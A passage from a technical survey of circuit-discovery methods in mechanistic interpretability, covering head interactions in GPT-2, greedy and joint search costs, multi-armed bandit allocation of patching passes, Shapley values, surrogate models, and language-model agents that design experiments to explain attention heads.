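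The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.51 for these prompts in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-2 Small, it rose to 0.92 when the corrupted prompts only swapped the two names. Making the corrupted prompts closer to the originals shrinks the interactions, as the bound predicts, but it also removes differences that some heads respond to. For example, four induction heads help to detect the repetition. Noising would leave all of them out of the top 26 with swapped names, but it ranks one of them second with unrelated names.

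Interactions multiply when several heads change together. For two heads, the *cross-interaction* is the effect of corrupting both minus the two separate effects. It is +1 for the OR gate and −1 for the AND gate, the opposite signs to INT. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such terms, one for every subset of two or more heads, so nobody can measure them all. Measuring selected ones still reveals a lot:

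| Head | Noising effect in the intact model | After ablating the name movers |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10.2, a backup head | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2, a backup head | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10.7, a negative head | −1.25 | 0.27 |

A positive effect means the head raises the logit difference. Heads 11.2 and 10.7 change from harmful to helpful once the name movers are removed. A greedy search that deletes any head whose removal does not lower the logit difference would delete these two if it tested them first, but keep them if it had already deleted the name movers.

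A single head's interaction term doesn't show which other heads it interacts with. Four backup heads that behave like name movers had negative interaction terms, as heads in an OR gate would. But ablating the name movers barely changed the effects of three of these backup heads, with cross-interactions of at most 0.02. Head 10.2, by contrast, had a small interaction term of −0.07 but clearly takes over when the name movers fail.

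Groups of heads also interact. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08, towards the wrong name, when the circuit is ablated. This complicates backward searches such as ACDC, because the effect of a late deletion depends on how much of the rest of the model remains.

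### Scoring sets of heads together

A researcher can score the whole set of heads that each addition would produce, rather than scoring heads separately. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) do this with Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. Each prompt contains 200 symbols, a mixture of Bs and Cs, and they measure the model's preference between two unrelated words, such as "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. They look for the heads responsible for the shift in preference when the prompt changes from 50 Bs and 150 Cs to 150 Bs and 50 Cs.

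The score combines two tests of a set. Removal is the share of the shift that disappears when the researcher ablates the set. Recovery is how closely the researcher can reproduce the shift by patching in the set's average outputs from the other kind of prompt, averaged over both directions. Each is at most 1, and both penalise overshooting. The search takes the mean of the two:

$$Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{removal} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{recovery}$$

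This helps with both gates. If ablation acts like corruption, one head of the AND gate scores 1 for removal and 0.5 for recovery, so *Q* is 0.75. One head of the OR gate scores 0 and 0.5, so *Q* is 0.25. For either gate, *Q* is 1 for the complete pair. A search that starts with no heads and adds the best one each time therefore increases *Q* with each head it adds, whichever gate the heads form.

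Li and colleagues first rank all heads by how much their outputs directly favour one word over the other. They keep 192, test those individually, and keep 48. The greedy search then adds up to 12 of these heads, one at a time, testing every remaining candidate together with the current set at each step. It tests at most 48 + 47 + … + 37 = 510 sets, compared with about 70 billion possible sets of 12. If each set takes one ablation and one patch on each of the 96 selection prompts, this stage needs at most about 98,000 passes.

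They compared the result with the same number of heads ranked by individual patching. These are the sums of removal and recovery, for which the maximum is 2:

| Arrangement of the symbols | Heads | Joint search | Individual ranking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All Bs first | 1 | 1.880 | 1.865 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 1.414 | 1.285 |
| Alternating | 3 | 1.830 | 1.695 |
| Random | about 7 | 1.689 | 1.520 |

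The joint search did better each time, but Li and colleagues caution that selecting the same number of heads doesn't mean using the same amount of compute to search. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of greedy search, because the joint search used many more evaluations and optimised the score used for the comparison, whereas the individual ranking used recovery in one direction only. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of forward passes and rank the individual heads by *Q*.

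There is better evidence that the selected heads matter. Li and colleagues chose eight heads using only symbolic prompts with yes/no answers, then ablated them while the model judged which of two states had more written reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating random sets of heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points.

Greedy addition also has a mathematical guarantee under two conditions. If adding a head never lowers the score, and the separate gains of any heads add up to at least a fraction γ of their joint gain, the greedy set achieves at least 1 − *e*<sup>−γ</sup> of the best possible score for its size. This is 63% for γ = 1 and 39% for γ = 0.5. If the score counted only restored behaviour, an AND gate, where neither head restores any behaviour alone, would give γ = 0 and no guarantee. Li and colleagues prove the result for a simpler score than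 *Q*. They found that adding a head sometimes lowered *Q*, so the guarantee does not apply to their actual search.

### Remedies and their price

For the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, with 200 prompts per test, the main remedies take the following numbers of patched passes:

| Search | Tests | Patched passes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Greedy deletion, one order | 144 | 28,800 |
| Greedy deletion and greedy restoration | 288 | 57,600 |
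| Greedy deletion in five orders | 720 | 144,000 |
| All pairs among 40 shortlisted heads | 780 | 156,000 |
| Backward elimination down to 26 heads | 10,089 | 2,017,800 |
| All pairs | 10,296 | 2,059,200 |

Searching in several random orders and keeping every head that survives at least once works well for small OR gates. Each order keeps only one of the gate's interchangeable heads. If there are two, five orders miss one of them only one time in 16. If there are eight, five orders find at most five, and finding all eight takes about 22 orders on average. Circuits also vary between samples of prompts, so every order should use the same prompts.

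Searching in both directions is usually a better use of the budget, because it handles simple AND and OR gates of any size with only twice the passes. It is less reliable when several gates feed into one another. Testing pairs shows which heads interact, but it misses an OR gate with three inputs, because the behaviour persists when any two are removed. Testing all 9,880 triples among 40 heads would take nearly two million passes.

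Backtracking revisits earlier decisions, for example by restoring each deleted head to the finished circuit and removing each head that stayed. One round takes another 144 tests. Backtracking can correct a deletion that seemed harmless but became damaging after later ones, but it can't recover the missing half of an OR gate, because restoring A to a circuit that already contains B changes nothing.

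A check that takes far fewer passes does reveal that kind of omission. The researcher ablates the finished circuit inside the otherwise intact model, which takes 200 passes. If much of the behaviour survives, other heads can replace the ones the search found. The researcher can then find which ones took over by sweeping the remaining heads with the circuit still ablated, which takes at most another 28,800 passes. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in much the same way, by knocking out the name movers first.

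## Dividing prompts among candidates

The greedy searches above used 200 prompts for every test, whether a head had almost no effect or was nearly tied for first place. A researcher can save passes by testing some heads on fewer prompts. Each head has an unknown average effect, and each patched pass on a new prompt gives one noisy measurement of that effect. Statisticians call dividing prompts among heads in this way a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.

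The gambler wants to win as much as possible while learning which machine is best, but a researcher only needs the final answer to be right and gains nothing from patching strong heads repeatedly. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, point out that a good strategy for the gambler isn't necessarily good for finding the best option.

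### Successive halving

*Successive halving* suits a researcher who has a fixed budget and wants to find the strongest head. The researcher tests every head on a few prompts, drops the weaker half, and repeats until one head is left. Every round gets the same share of the budget, so the number of prompts per head roughly doubles each time. Jamieson and Talwalkar used the method to choose training settings for machine learning models and credited it to Karnin and colleagues (2013).

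With 144 heads the search takes eight rounds. A budget of 14,400 patched passes allows about 1,800 per round:

| Round | Heads tested | New prompts per head | Total prompts per head so far |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 144 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 72 | 25 | 37 |
| 3 | 36 | 50 | 87 |
| 4 | 18 | 100 | 187 |
| 5 | 9 | 200 | 387 |
| 6 | 5 | 360 | 747 |
| 7 | 3 | 600 | 1,347 |
| 8 | 2 | 900 | 2,247 |

The winner gets 2,247 prompts, whereas an even split would give each head 100. Suppose again that the difference between two heads' effects has a standard deviation of 1.37 across prompts. The standard error of the difference between the two finalists is then 0.03, compared with 0.14 under an even split. If their true effects differ by 0.1, an even split would rank the weaker head higher about 23% of the time, while the final round would almost never do so.

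This calculation assumes that all heads in a round share the same prompts. Sharing also limits the number of clean and corrupted runs, which the 14,400 passes don't include. Successive halving needs 4,494 of these runs, while the even split needs only 200. With the same total compute, the even split could use about 129 prompts per head, which hardly changes the comparison.

The saving depends on how far the other heads are behind the best one. According to *A framework for Multi-A(rmed)/B(andit) testing with online FDR control* (2017), good adaptive methods can find the best option with a number of tests that grows in proportion to

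$$\sum_{i \neq \text{best}} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

where Δ<sub>*i*</sub> is the gap between the best option's average and that of option *i*. If one head is 0.2 behind the best and the other 142 are 1 behind, the sum is 25 + 142 = 167. An even split has to give every head as many prompts as the closest rival needs, so the corresponding figure is 144 × 25 = 3,600, or about 22 times as much. If all 143 rivals were 0.2 behind, the sum would be 3,575 and adapting would save almost nothing. GPT-2 Small is probably closer to the first case, since only about ten heads stand out.

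### Heads that matter on few prompts

The first round is the riskiest because it drops 72 heads on the basis of 12 prompts each. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 4 on one prompt in 20 and does nothing on the others, for an average effect of 0.2. There is a 54% chance that the first 12 prompts include none where the head has an effect. The head then scores zero, and if the search ranks heads by the size of their effects, it will almost certainly drop this one. With an even split, each head gets 100 prompts, and the chance of missing the effect falls to 0.6%.

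Such heads plausibly exist even in a narrow task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can use different mechanisms for different prompts in a single task's dataset, and that existing methods can merge these mechanisms into one circuit. It proposes grouping the prompts by mechanism and searching for a circuit in each group separately. A head that matters on one prompt in 20 overall could then matter on most prompts in its group, but each extra group needs its own search.

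If the researcher already knows that the task has several types of prompt, including every type in every round takes less compute than enlarging the first round. Otherwise, a larger first round is the best protection. A first round of 59 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one where the head in the example matters. This takes 8,496 passes, more than half the budget, but the winner would still get about 1,100 prompts if the remaining passes were split equally among the other seven rounds. The head has little chance of getting past the first round without a relevant prompt, and a single one may not be enough.

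### Confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

Successive halving drops half the heads even when the results are too close to separate them, and it gives no measure of confidence in the winner. *Confidence-bound* methods keep an interval around each head's estimated effect and use it to decide which heads need more prompts. Contrastive hierarchical ablation used the upper end of such an interval to discard groups of neurons. For single heads, the rule depends on the target:

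| Target | Heads that get more prompts |
|---|---|
| The strongest head | Those whose upper bound is above the leader's lower bound |
| The *k* strongest heads | Those whose interval contains the *k*th largest estimate |
| Every head above a threshold | Those whose interval contains the threshold |

The search stops when no head needs more prompts or, in the first case, when no head other than the leader does. As before, the intervals have to allow for repeated checking, and the researcher has to set a margin for near ties. Successive halving can also find the *k* strongest heads by stopping when *k* remain. It is poorly suited to finding all heads above a threshold, because the researcher doesn't know in advance how many there are.

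A search for the strongest attention head always returns one, even if no head matters. *A framework for Multi-A(rmed)/B(andit) testing with online FDR control* addresses this by requiring the winner to beat a control option by a chosen margin. In a patching experiment, the control could be a patch from another prompt with the same answer, which should have little effect on average.

The best-known confidence-bound rule, UCB1, always tests the option with the highest upper bound:

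$$\text{score}_i = \text{mean}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

Here *t* is the number of tests so far and *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number that went to option *i*. A head can score highly because its effect is large or because the researcher has tested it only a few times. UCB1 is designed to maximize total reward, so it eventually gives most of its tests to the leading option. It also assumes that every result lies between 0 and 1, so logit differences need rescaling.

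In *Thompson sampling*, the researcher keeps a probability distribution for each head's effect, draws one random value from each, and tests the head with the highest draw. Suppose a test succeeds when the patch raises the logit difference by at least 0.5. Head A has succeeded on 8 of 10 prompts and head B on 1 of 2. If every success rate was considered equally likely before testing, B draws the higher value about 18% of the time. B therefore gets some of the next tests, and its share shrinks if it keeps failing.

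Plain Thompson sampling has the same weakness as UCB1. Once it assigns A a 95% probability of being best, it tests the other heads only 5% of the time, so the remaining uncertainty shrinks slowly. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) introduces a *top-two* version, which often sets aside its first choice and redraws until a different option ranks first. This version tests the leader's closest rivals much more often and is far better at finding the best option. Top-two sampling therefore suits a search for the single strongest head, while the interval rules are more natural for finding the *k* strongest heads or those above a threshold.

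### Neuron Shapley

An early search of this kind inside a network comes from Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*. They looked for the 100 most important of 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier. (A filter is a unit that responds to one pattern anywhere in an image.) Their measure of importance also deals with interchangeable components, which single ablations miss. It is the *Shapley value* from game theory, the average change in performance when a component joins a random set of the others:

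$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[V(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}) - V(S_\pi^i)\right]$$

Here π is a random order of all the components, *S*<sub>π</sub><sup>*i*</sup> is the set of components before *i* in that order, and *V* is the network's performance with only the components in a set intact. In the OR gate from the last section, whichever head comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. The heads in the AND and ADDER gates also have values of 0.5, so the Shapley value shows that a component matters but not how it combines with others.

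Ghorbani and Zou estimated these values by removing filters in random orders, setting each removed filter to its mean output and recording the drop in accuracy. To save computation, they stopped measuring further removals in an order once accuracy was so low that the network had effectively stopped working. They also applied the interval rule for the *k* strongest, taking more samples only for filters whose interval contained the 100th largest estimate.

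In SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples with the interval rule, compared with about 100,000 without it. The values estimated with and without the rule had a rank correlation of 0.988. Stopping early within each order reduced the computation by roughly another factor of ten.

Removing the top ten filters found in Inception-v3 lowered accuracy on held-out images from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Removing the top 30 reduced accuracy to chance. When a gradient-based method chose the filters, reaching chance took about twice as many.

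Shapley values still take a lot of computation. At 10,000 samples per head, estimating them for GPT-2 Small's 144 heads would take at least 1.44 million evaluations, 100 times the budget in the successive halving example. Fewer evaluations could be enough if the heads' contributions vary less between samples. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of sampling in networks that learn a series of tasks.

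### Bandit pruning

In *Structured Neuron Pruning in Deep Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ameen and Vadera (2026) search for neurons they can safely delete. Each test masks one neuron on a small batch of data and measures how the loss (the network's error) changes, which takes one pass with the neuron and one without. They convert the change into a reward between 0 and 1 that is high when the loss barely rises or falls. At the end, they permanently delete the neurons with the highest average rewards.

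One pruning study tested eight bandit selection rules, including UCB1 and Thompson sampling. In one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, deleting half of the 4,096 neurons with the best of these rules raised accuracy from 56% to 58%. Deleting the neurons with the smallest weights instead gave 53%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the bandit methods, because each bandit result is the best from eight rules. All eight rules tied for best in five of the 14 deep-learning comparisons.

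It isn't clear that adapting produced the gains. Ameen and Vadera set the budget to at least twice the number of neurons. In a layer of 512 neurons, UCB1 first tests each neuron once. The bonus it assigns is then 3.53 for a neuron with one test and 2.50 for a neuron with two. This gap is larger than any possible difference in reward, so every neuron gets a second test before any gets a third. With a budget of exactly twice the number of neurons, UCB1 therefore splits the tests evenly. Their baselines don't include an even split, so the advantage may come from measuring the loss directly instead of relying on weights or activations.

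Finding neurons that are safe to remove is also a different aim from explanation. A pruning search concentrates on the neurons that matter least and gives every sufficiently harmful removal a reward of zero, so it can't rank the neurons that matter most. A neuron with a backup looks safe to remove, but a complete explanation should include both the neuron and its backup. For pruning, it is enough to check how well the smaller network performs.

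*AblateCell* (2026) applies UCB to a different kind of ablation, removing parts of a biology model's code, then training and evaluating the altered model. Each test takes far more compute than a forward pass, so choosing tests well matters more. In GEARS, a model that predicts how genetic changes affect a cell, the search found one component whose removal raised the mean squared error by 89.7%.

### Predicting the results of untested interventions

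With the methods so far, a researcher learns about a head only by testing it. A *surrogate model* predicts the results of new interventions from the results of past ones, so one test can provide information about many others. The researcher fits the surrogate to the existing results, uses it to choose the next test, then refits it with the new result. In sparse recovery, the researcher also fits a predictor but chooses all the masks in advance.

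*Bayesian optimisation* uses a surrogate that gives both a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for each possible intervention. A common rule chooses the test with the greatest *expected improvement* over the best result so far, *f*\*:

$$EI = (\mu - f^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - f^*}{\sigma}$$

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best score so far is 1.0. An intervention with a predicted score of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.11. An intervention with a predicted score of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6 has an expected improvement of 0.15, so the researcher tests it first. A researcher who wants an accurate predictor rather than the best intervention would instead test the intervention with the largest standard deviation.

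*Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used expected improvement to find edits that make a model follow instructions. The researchers worked with *features* from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. They selected the *k* features that most consistently indicated compliance with the instruction and the *k* that most consistently indicated a violation. The search then adjusted how much to add to each of these 2*k* features. Each edit's score combined compliance, output quality and a penalty for needless refusals.

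On Zhao and colleagues' own benchmark, the edits made three models follow instructions 2.3 to 3 times as often as they did unedited. But the search used the same small batch of examples throughout, and the model being edited scored its own responses. An edit could therefore score well because it suited those examples or that model's judgement. Zhao and colleagues used a different model, GPT-4o, to judge the final outputs on the benchmark. Their results show that the edits change behaviour, but the edited features may not be the ones the unedited model relies on.

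Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, tested how much a surrogate improves with more interventions. He built networks with known critical, redundant and cooperating components, then trained a surrogate on the effects of removing components singly and in pairs. Increasing the number of pairwise tests from 4 to 56 reduced the average error on new interventions from 0.0335 to 0.0148 and raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.63 to 0.88. In a separate experiment, the error was 0.0138 with the correct data and 0.0740 when he shuffled the results among the interventions.

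However, a rule for choosing informative tests was no more efficient than random choice. The predictor identified redundant pairs well but did not reliably identify pairs that work together. Fitting a surrogate can therefore be worthwhile even when choosing tests adaptively does not help.

Gradient estimates can also serve as a surrogate, and a few exact patches can correct them. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that the estimates for many components err in the same direction on a given prompt. Their method, GUIDED-AP, runs exact patches on a sample of components with both large and small estimates, then adds the sample's median error to the estimate for every untested component. It uses the rest of the budget to patch the components with the largest estimates. On MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, GUIDED-AP reduced the average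 error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same runtime only to patch the components with the largest estimates.

The correction improves accuracy more than it helps find the strongest components, because adding the same number to the estimate for every untested component doesn't change their ranking. To estimate average effects over many prompts, Zhang and colleagues instead learn a separate correction for each component from a few calibration prompts. For attention heads on a factual task, this reduced the error in the average effects by 75% to 79%. They also point out that the size of an estimate's error is enough to decide what to test, but correcting the estimate also requires the sign. If the estimate is far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest, no fixed correction helps, but the component is still worth testing.

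A surrogate can also be a language model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to predict whether a patch would change the output, and Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of its own results. Training takes many real patches, so this only makes sense if a researcher needs predictions for many more patches.

Using a surrogate to choose tests is generally safer than using it to replace their results. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two uses when estimating a model's average error from a limited number of labelled examples. When the surrogates took little compute to build, using them only to choose examples was more reliable than also using them to fill in missing labels. GUIDED-AP fills in untested effects, but it first measures how wrong the estimates are. A search that uses a surrogate should still test its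 final candidates directly.

### Few direct uses in circuit discovery

No published circuit-discovery method seems to divide patching passes among components with successive halving, confidence bounds or Thompson sampling. The closest methods adapt in other ways. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to remove edges from a network, with a reward based on the faithfulness of what remains. The aim is to learn a search procedure that works on new behaviours, instead of starting from scratch each time.

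van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, use an evolutionary search called PATCHES. It draws a batch of random masks over all the components, scores the circuit that each leaves intact, and shifts the next batch towards the masks that did best. The score to minimise is the number of components plus a penalty for performance below a required level. Because PATCHES scores whole sets, the result doesn't depend on the order of deletions. They applied it to a transformer that writes equations to fit data and found smaller circuits than deleting components one at a time.

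Their results also depended heavily on the choice of score. For the logarithm, they searched on 100 expressions and tested the circuits on 400 others. The search using logits found a 47-component circuit that never ranked the logarithm first, while the search using accuracy found a 50-component circuit that ranked it first 66% of the time. Neither circuit closely matches the full model, which ranked it first 31% of the time.

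One likely reason for the lack of bandit methods is that gradients already give a good shortlist with little compute, and testing every head in a small model is feasible. Bandit methods would help most where gradients aren't available and each measurement is noisy and needs a lot of compute, such as when a researcher ablates a head and grades a long written answer. The top candidate's estimated effect will still tend to be too high, because it was selected for its high results, so a researcher should measure it again on new prompts.

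## Language-model agents that choose the next experiment

The searches so far choose the next test by a fixed rule, such as splitting every group whose upper bound is at least 0.2. An *agent* instead uses a large language model, which reads the results, states a hypothesis in words, designs a test, writes the code or commands to run it, and decides whether to run another. This lets it try experiments that nobody listed in advance, such as checking whether a head that copies people's names also copies company names.

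In the main studies of attention heads and MLPs, the agent starts with a circuit that researchers have already found and has to explain what each component does. It therefore chooses which tests to run on a component, but not which components to look for.

### One head from observation to revision

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain). In one test, it had to explain ten components that Llama-3-8B might use to add three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, HyVE analysed head 16.1 like this:

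1. *Observation.* The agent wrote and ran code to inspect the head. At the last token, most of the head's attention went to the third number.
2. *Hypothesis.* Head 16.1 is a main route that carries the third number to the last token.
3. *Validation plan.* If so, ablating the head should lower accuracy a lot.
4. *Execution.* The agent ran the ablation and accuracy did not fall, so it rejected the hypothesis.
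5. *Revision.* Head 16.1 is a backup that matters only when heads 15.3 and 15.31, which carry the same number, are missing.
6. *Second test.* Ablating all three heads lowered accuracy well below the level with only the other two ablated, so the agent accepted the new hypothesis.

This is consistent with Khan and colleagues' own measurements, in which ablating heads 15.3 and 15.31 left accuracy at 41%, and ablating head 16.1 as well reduced it to 12%.

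As in the OR-gate problem, ablating heads one at a time shows an effect of about zero for head 16.1, and testing every set of three among the ten components would take 120 ablations. The agent chose the right set without trying others first, probably because its instructions listed the components it had already explained.

HyVE allows three hypotheses per component and five attempts at running code in each stage. If the agent runs out of hypotheses, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. HyVE also instructs the agent to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation, which makes a vague hypothesis harder to retain.

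### Weak plans and broken code

Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small transformers with 163 components whose roles they knew, because the models had been trained to contain planted circuits. These are the results with four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder 30B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct role category, out of five | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
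| Quality of role description, 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Soundness of validation plans, 0 to 2 | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The role categories in this benchmark are fairly easy to guess, because 72 of the 120 MLPs are "mappers" and 32 of the 43 attention components are "aggregators". Labeling every MLP a mapper and every attention component an aggregator would score 0.64 without any experiments, so Qwen's 0.67 is barely better than that baseline. The written descriptions are a harder test, and the best language model scored only 0.59 on them.

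The three proprietary models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations. On a sample of 17 components, human ratings of this fit averaged 1.94 out of 2 for each model. Most failures came later, when the models designed experiments and wrote the code to run them. GPT-5.4 had the soundest plans, but nearly half of its code failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more reliable code but designed weaker experiments. Common coding errors included mismatched array sizes and counting token positions from the wrong place.

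A weak plan often tests whether a component matters when the hypothesis is about how it works. One head in the benchmark helps compute what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". An agent planned to ablate it and see whether the output stopped tracking that fraction. This would show that the head is needed, but not whether it averages over all earlier positions or attends mainly to the "x" tokens. One of the final descriptions got this point wrong. The plan ratings are somewhat subjective, and on a larger sample, agreement between the two human raters was 0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

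The experiments improve the answers. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage, the share of correct task descriptions fell by 14 percentage points with Gemini and 10 with Claude, but by only 3 with GPT-5.4 and 1 with Qwen.

Agents that did well on small planted circuits did not always do well on Llama-3-8B. Claude explained eight of the ten components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had done best at describing tasks on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong. Gemini often treated a component as important because the component's output pointed towards the right answer, even when ablating it changed almost nothing.

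### Six published circuits

Natural circuits, unlike planted ones, have no known answers, so the obvious comparison is with published human research. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on six circuits in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Two handle indirect object identification, one in GPT-2 Small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four complete a date range with a later year, finish an acronym, name an object's colour, and recall which object is in a box.

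The agent used Claude Opus 4.1 and studied one component at a time, starting from 20 prompts. It could look up token positions and attention weights, patch activations, and apply the *logit lens*, which converts a component's output directly into scores for the next token. After each set of results, it wrote several competing hypotheses and chose more tests. It stopped when it wrote a final hypothesis instead of requesting another experiment.

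For head 9.9 in GPT-2 Small, the agent first found that over 80% of the attention went to the person who was not giving the object. It then tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names, added a third person and patched in activations from other prompts. It concluded that the head identifies the human recipient of an action and does not respond in the same way to companies. This conclusion fits the results, but it wrongly attributes the choice of name to head 9.9. Earlier heads determine which name to copy, and head 9.9 copies it. This mistake is easy to make when studying each component separately.

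The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component over 4.5 rounds. Haklay and colleagues compared it with a *one-shot* system, in which the same language model received a fixed set of results, including patches from ten random counterfactual prompts, and answered once. Another language model, GPT-5, scored each explanation against the published ones. Both systems did fairly well, but neither consistently matched the human analyses. The agent did about as well as the one-shot system, so choosing its own experiments gave it no consistent advantage on these scores.

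### Memory, guesses and disputed labels

That result is hard to interpret because Claude could already recall at least one of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it to describe the indirect object circuit without running anything, it gave the published role of at least 16 of the 18 heads. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. The agent's analysis gave no sign of Claude's recall. It never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms.

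To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Accuracy fell substantially when α was above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain the scores. Below that, accuracy barely changed, which could mean that the agent was using its memory or that it could still see the pattern. For example, if a head gives 0.87 of its attention to the right name, then with α at 0.7 the name keeps about 0.26, and 0.61 usually moves to another token. If the shuffle differs between prompts, the right name is still the only token that stands out consistently, so an agent with no memory of the circuit could also succeed.

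Avoiding famous circuits only partly solves the problem. Claude didn't recognise the box task, but it still guessed, from a single example prompt, a sequence of steps similar to the published one. Published circuits tend to involve a few familiar operations, such as finding a repeated word or copying an earlier one, so a plausible guess is often close.

The published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier research described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that this token received the most attention only 42% of the time on 150 ordinary text samples. In the box task, 40 heads are labelled "value fetchers", which should attend to the correct object and copy it. Only 12 attended most strongly to that object in more than half of 500 examples. An agent that describes the other 28 heads differently may lose marks for a correct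 description.

Scoring only the final answer also doesn't show how the agent reached it. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of their tasks, with both using the same language model. Both described 77% of the tasks correctly, but Claude Code intervened on the model under study in only 15 of the 31. In another 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. A researcher judging an agent should therefore read the record of its experiments and check that an intervention supports each causal claim.

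### Swapping heads with the same function

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They make two separate swaps for each pair of heads. One exchanges the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, and the other exchanges the value and output weights, which determine what it writes to the residual stream. The distance between heads *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> is

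$$d(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{JSD_{KQ}} + \sqrt{JSD_{OV}}\right)$$

where each *JSD* (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much a swap changes the next-token probabilities. With 40 prompts, the 153 pairs among 18 heads take 12,240 forward passes.

The agent's explanations sort the heads into groups, and the *silhouette score* measures how well those groups fit the distances. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), so 1 is ideal and a negative value means that the head is closer to another group. These are the average scores for the five circuits that Haklay and colleagues tested this way:

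| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 Small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours, GPT-2 Medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random groupings in every case but usually fell short of the published groups. For the GPT-2 Small indirect object circuit, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the published grouping (rank correlation 0.74), but for Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship (0.03).

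The test evaluates the groups but not their descriptions, so an agent could group the right heads together and still be wrong about what they do. Backup heads are another difficulty, because if the model can do without either of two heads, swapping them may change little even when their functions differ. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept, and it seems most useful as a check alongside ablations.

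### More rounds and better questions

An agent can also revise its explanations of sparse autoencoder features. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, which writes prompts that should activate a feature and similar prompts that should not. It then measures the activations and revises its description of the feature, up to four times. In one case, a one-shot label described a feature as expressing knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. InterpAgent's revisions added that the feature responds to informal French.

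Across many features, a revised description ranked first 79% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But each comparison had four revised descriptions and one original, so a revised one would rank first 80% of the time by chance if all five were equally good. These rates don't show that a typical revision is better than the original, and with GPT-4o mini the original ranked first more often than chance would predict. The agent also looked at the same data repeatedly, using the same scores to guide its revisions and to rank them.

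InterpAgent can also find features, but it relies mostly on a scripted statistical procedure. The procedure groups prompts by their activations, then tests which features are more active in one group than in the others. When applied to the neurons of a model trained on Python code, it found two of four neurons that researchers had identified by hand.

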